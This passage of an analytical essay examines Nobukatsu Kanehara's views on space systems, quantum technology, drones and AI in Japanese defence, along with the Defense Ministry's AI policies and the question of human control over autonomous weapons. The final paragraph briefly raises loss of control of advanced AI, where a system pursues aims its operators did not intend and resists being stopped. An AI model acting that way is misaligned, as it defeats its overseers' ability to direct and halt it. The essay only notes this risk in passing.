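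Kanehara's remedy is to make space systems more resilient. He mentions commercial constellations, which put many satellites into low orbit so that losing a few matters less, and Japan's new Space Operations Squadron, which had begun to improve monitoring of objects in orbit. Ukraine's use of the Starlink constellation soon supported the idea. It also showed that an army relying on a private network depends on the owner's decisions, a drawback Kanehara does not discuss.

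He expects even more from quantum technology. He writes that whoever dominates it will win on the battlefields of this century, and that it will transform society within 10 to 20 years. One example is a quantum gyroscope, a very precise motion sensor that would let submarines navigate without surfacing for a GPS fix. Unmanned submarines could then attack enemy ports accurately. Kanehara says the device would work by geomagnetism, but a gyroscope measures rotation, and navigation by the Earth's magnetic field is a separate technique. He also says it would make GPS satellites obsolete, though neither technique would replace the time signals they supply.

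His warning about codes is sounder, because an enemy can store encrypted messages today and read them once it has a powerful enough quantum computer. New forms of encryption can protect future messages but not those an enemy has already copied, so governments have reason to change their systems before such computers exist.

### Drones and a shrinking army

Kanehara calls the unmanned battlefield "a global trend". Drones cost less than manned weapons, and an unmanned fighter is expendable, needs no oxygen and can make turns that would injure a pilot. Drones can also attack in swarms or destroy themselves in striking a target. He cites the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, in which Azerbaijan used drones heavily and defeated Armenia. Azerbaijan was also much richer, and many of Armenia's air defences were old, so the war is better evidence of how drones perform against a poorly protected army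 than against China's.

His best argument for Japan is demographic. He expects China and the developed countries to have fewer soldiers as their populations age and shrink, and drones to take their place. In slides from March 2026, the Japan Ministry of Defense (2026) also cites population decline as an urgent reason to build up unmanned forces. The ministry had 100.1 billion yen for them in fiscal 2026 and aims to establish SHIELD, a coastal defence system of unmanned equipment, in fiscal 2027.

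The ministry has since considered acquiring about 52,000 unmanned systems over the five years from fiscal 2027, according to a preliminary draft described in Japan Today's *Japan mulls 52,000 unmanned systems target in 5-year defense buildup*. Yamaguchi (2026) reported in *Japan doubled defense spending to counter China* that Japan also wants underwater attack drones, which are close to Kanehara's idea of unmanned submarines. Kanehara's essay does not estimate how many drones Japan needs or list the types it should buy. Nor does it discuss whether to buy many cheap drones, which Japan would have to keep replacing, or fewer advanced ones with the range to operate far out at sea.

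Kanehara takes the United States as his model in space and computing. China was "deeply shocked" by the American victory over Iraq in 1991 and later tested its own weapon in orbit. He thinks Japan lags in military satellites and cyber weapons, and in these areas he mainly wants it to have the capabilities that the leading powers already have. He does not compare Japan with China and the United States in drones.

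### What Kanehara has said about AI

The kind of warfare Kanehara describes would rely heavily on AI. One operator cannot steer hundreds of drones, so a swarm needs software to coordinate it. Armed forces also want AI to take over the tasks he praises American computers for performing in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. His arguments therefore extend easily to AI, although that is not evidence of what he thinks of AI itself.

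He came closer to the subject in Singapore in February 2025, as a guest of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS). RSIS's *NSSP Seminars by Distinguished Visitor Professor Nobukatsu Kanehara* (2025) summarises two closed discussions and a public seminar. One closed discussion covered technology and security policy, including changes in warfare, cyber threats and Japan's response, and the other covered crisis management. Answering questions, Kanehara addressed "the implications of unregulated artificial intelligence" and technology policies that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) could explore.

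The summary does not quote Kanehara, name the implications or describe the policies. "Unregulated" may have been his word, a questioner's or the organiser's. He evidently commented on AI without rules, but the summary does not establish that he favours a particular kind of regulation.

The Defense Ministry has been far more explicit about the military value of AI. In September 2026, after studying the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, it said that combining AI with large numbers of drones had become an established way of fighting. It wanted the Self-Defense Forces to keep up with the speed of American decision-making, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026). Japan would be of little help in a joint operation if it took hours to make decisions that the United States makes in minutes.

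### Who decides when a weapon attacks

Kanehara gives half a sentence to the main ethical problem with unmanned weapons, the question of "who will make an ethical judgment at which stage". He immediately adds that these weapons are nevertheless much cheaper and more efficient than manned ones. He does not answer the question or treat it as a reason against acquiring the weapons.

People can control a weapon at different stages of an attack. They can approve each target, watch the weapon choose targets and step in to stop it, or launch it into an area and leave the rest to software. The last kind is a lethal autonomous weapon, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Armed forces that use swarms have more reason to use such weapons, because people cannot approve hundreds of attacks one by one in the time available, and jamming can cut the link to the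 operator.

The Defense Ministry gave a partial answer on 2 July 2024, when it published its first basic policy on AI, several years after the United States, Britain and France (RSIS, 2025). The policy covered uses from finding targets and supporting commanders to paperwork. People were to identify a problem and then use AI to overcome it. In *防衛省はなぜAI活用を急ぐのか 新指針ににじむ人口減少と予算への危機感*, 小島 (2026) describes this approach as somewhat restrained.

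A guideline on AI-equipped defence systems followed in 2025. An English summary from the Japan Ministry of Defense lists an unmanned combat support vessel, a ground vehicle and AI for unmanned aircraft among the relevant projects. Officials sort projects by risk and give the riskier ones a legal and policy review, then a technical one. The systems must comply with humanitarian law, which requires armed forces to distinguish military targets from civilians and take precautions to limit civilian harm. They must also allow "appropriate human involvement". The guideline covers research and development, so it does not govern how commanders use finished weapons.

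On 27 November 2026 the ministry went further with its Defense AI Vision, in which it calls for using AI to change how Japan's forces fight. The first of the Vision's five principles is that humans hold judgement and responsibility, according to 日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」 完全自律型の致死性兵器は「開発の意図ない」* (2026). The ministry also repeats that Japan has no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement. This commitment goes beyond anything in Kanehara's essay. But "involvement" could mean carefully approving each target or taking a few seconds to accept a machine's suggestion, and the ministry's wish for faster decisions makes the second more likely.

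In *The Impact of the Development and Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Yoshida, a researcher at the Japan Institute of International Affairs, discusses Israel's reported use of AI in Gaza to recognise targets and automate attacks. Yoshida warns that as such systems spread, more countries could misidentify targets and harm civilians, and authoritarian governments could use the technology to abuse human rights. Yoshida does not reject military AI altogether, and accepts that Ukraine has achieved a great deal at low cost with AI support systems and converted commercial drones.

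Habuchi, a vice admiral who headed the Maritime Self-Defense Force's staff college, raised similar concerns at a symposium at the Sasakawa Peace Foundation. They included autonomous weapons, excessive reliance on AI, and the state of ethical and international rules. Habuchi was giving a personal view, and nothing connects it to Kanehara.

### Escalation, error, misuse and loss of control

The risk Kanehara discusses most directly is misuse by an enemy. He describes hackers disabling a country's infrastructure, attackers hijacking satellites, and quantum computers exposing old secrets. In each case, he wants Japan to acquire better technology or the authority to use it. He treats falling behind as the greater danger, which is consistent with his belief that science decides wars.

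He says much less about what could go wrong when Japan uses the same tools. In the essay he recognises that hackers are hard to identify, but he does not consider that Japan might disable the wrong server, or that a foreign government might mistake a Japanese operation against its computers for the start of a larger attack. The risk of such mistakes is greater under his proposal than under the 2025 laws, because he wants a quick counterattack and does not mention an independent body to approve it. He also does not mention that a drone's software might misidentify civilians as soldiers.

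Neither the essay nor the Singapore summary mentions loss of control of advanced AI, in which a system pursues aims its operators did not intend and they cannot easily stop it. The essay appeared eight months before the release of ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention, so the omission is weak evidence that Kanehara was indifferent to the issue. The issue was well known by the time of the Singapore talks, and a discussion of "unregulated" AI could have included it.
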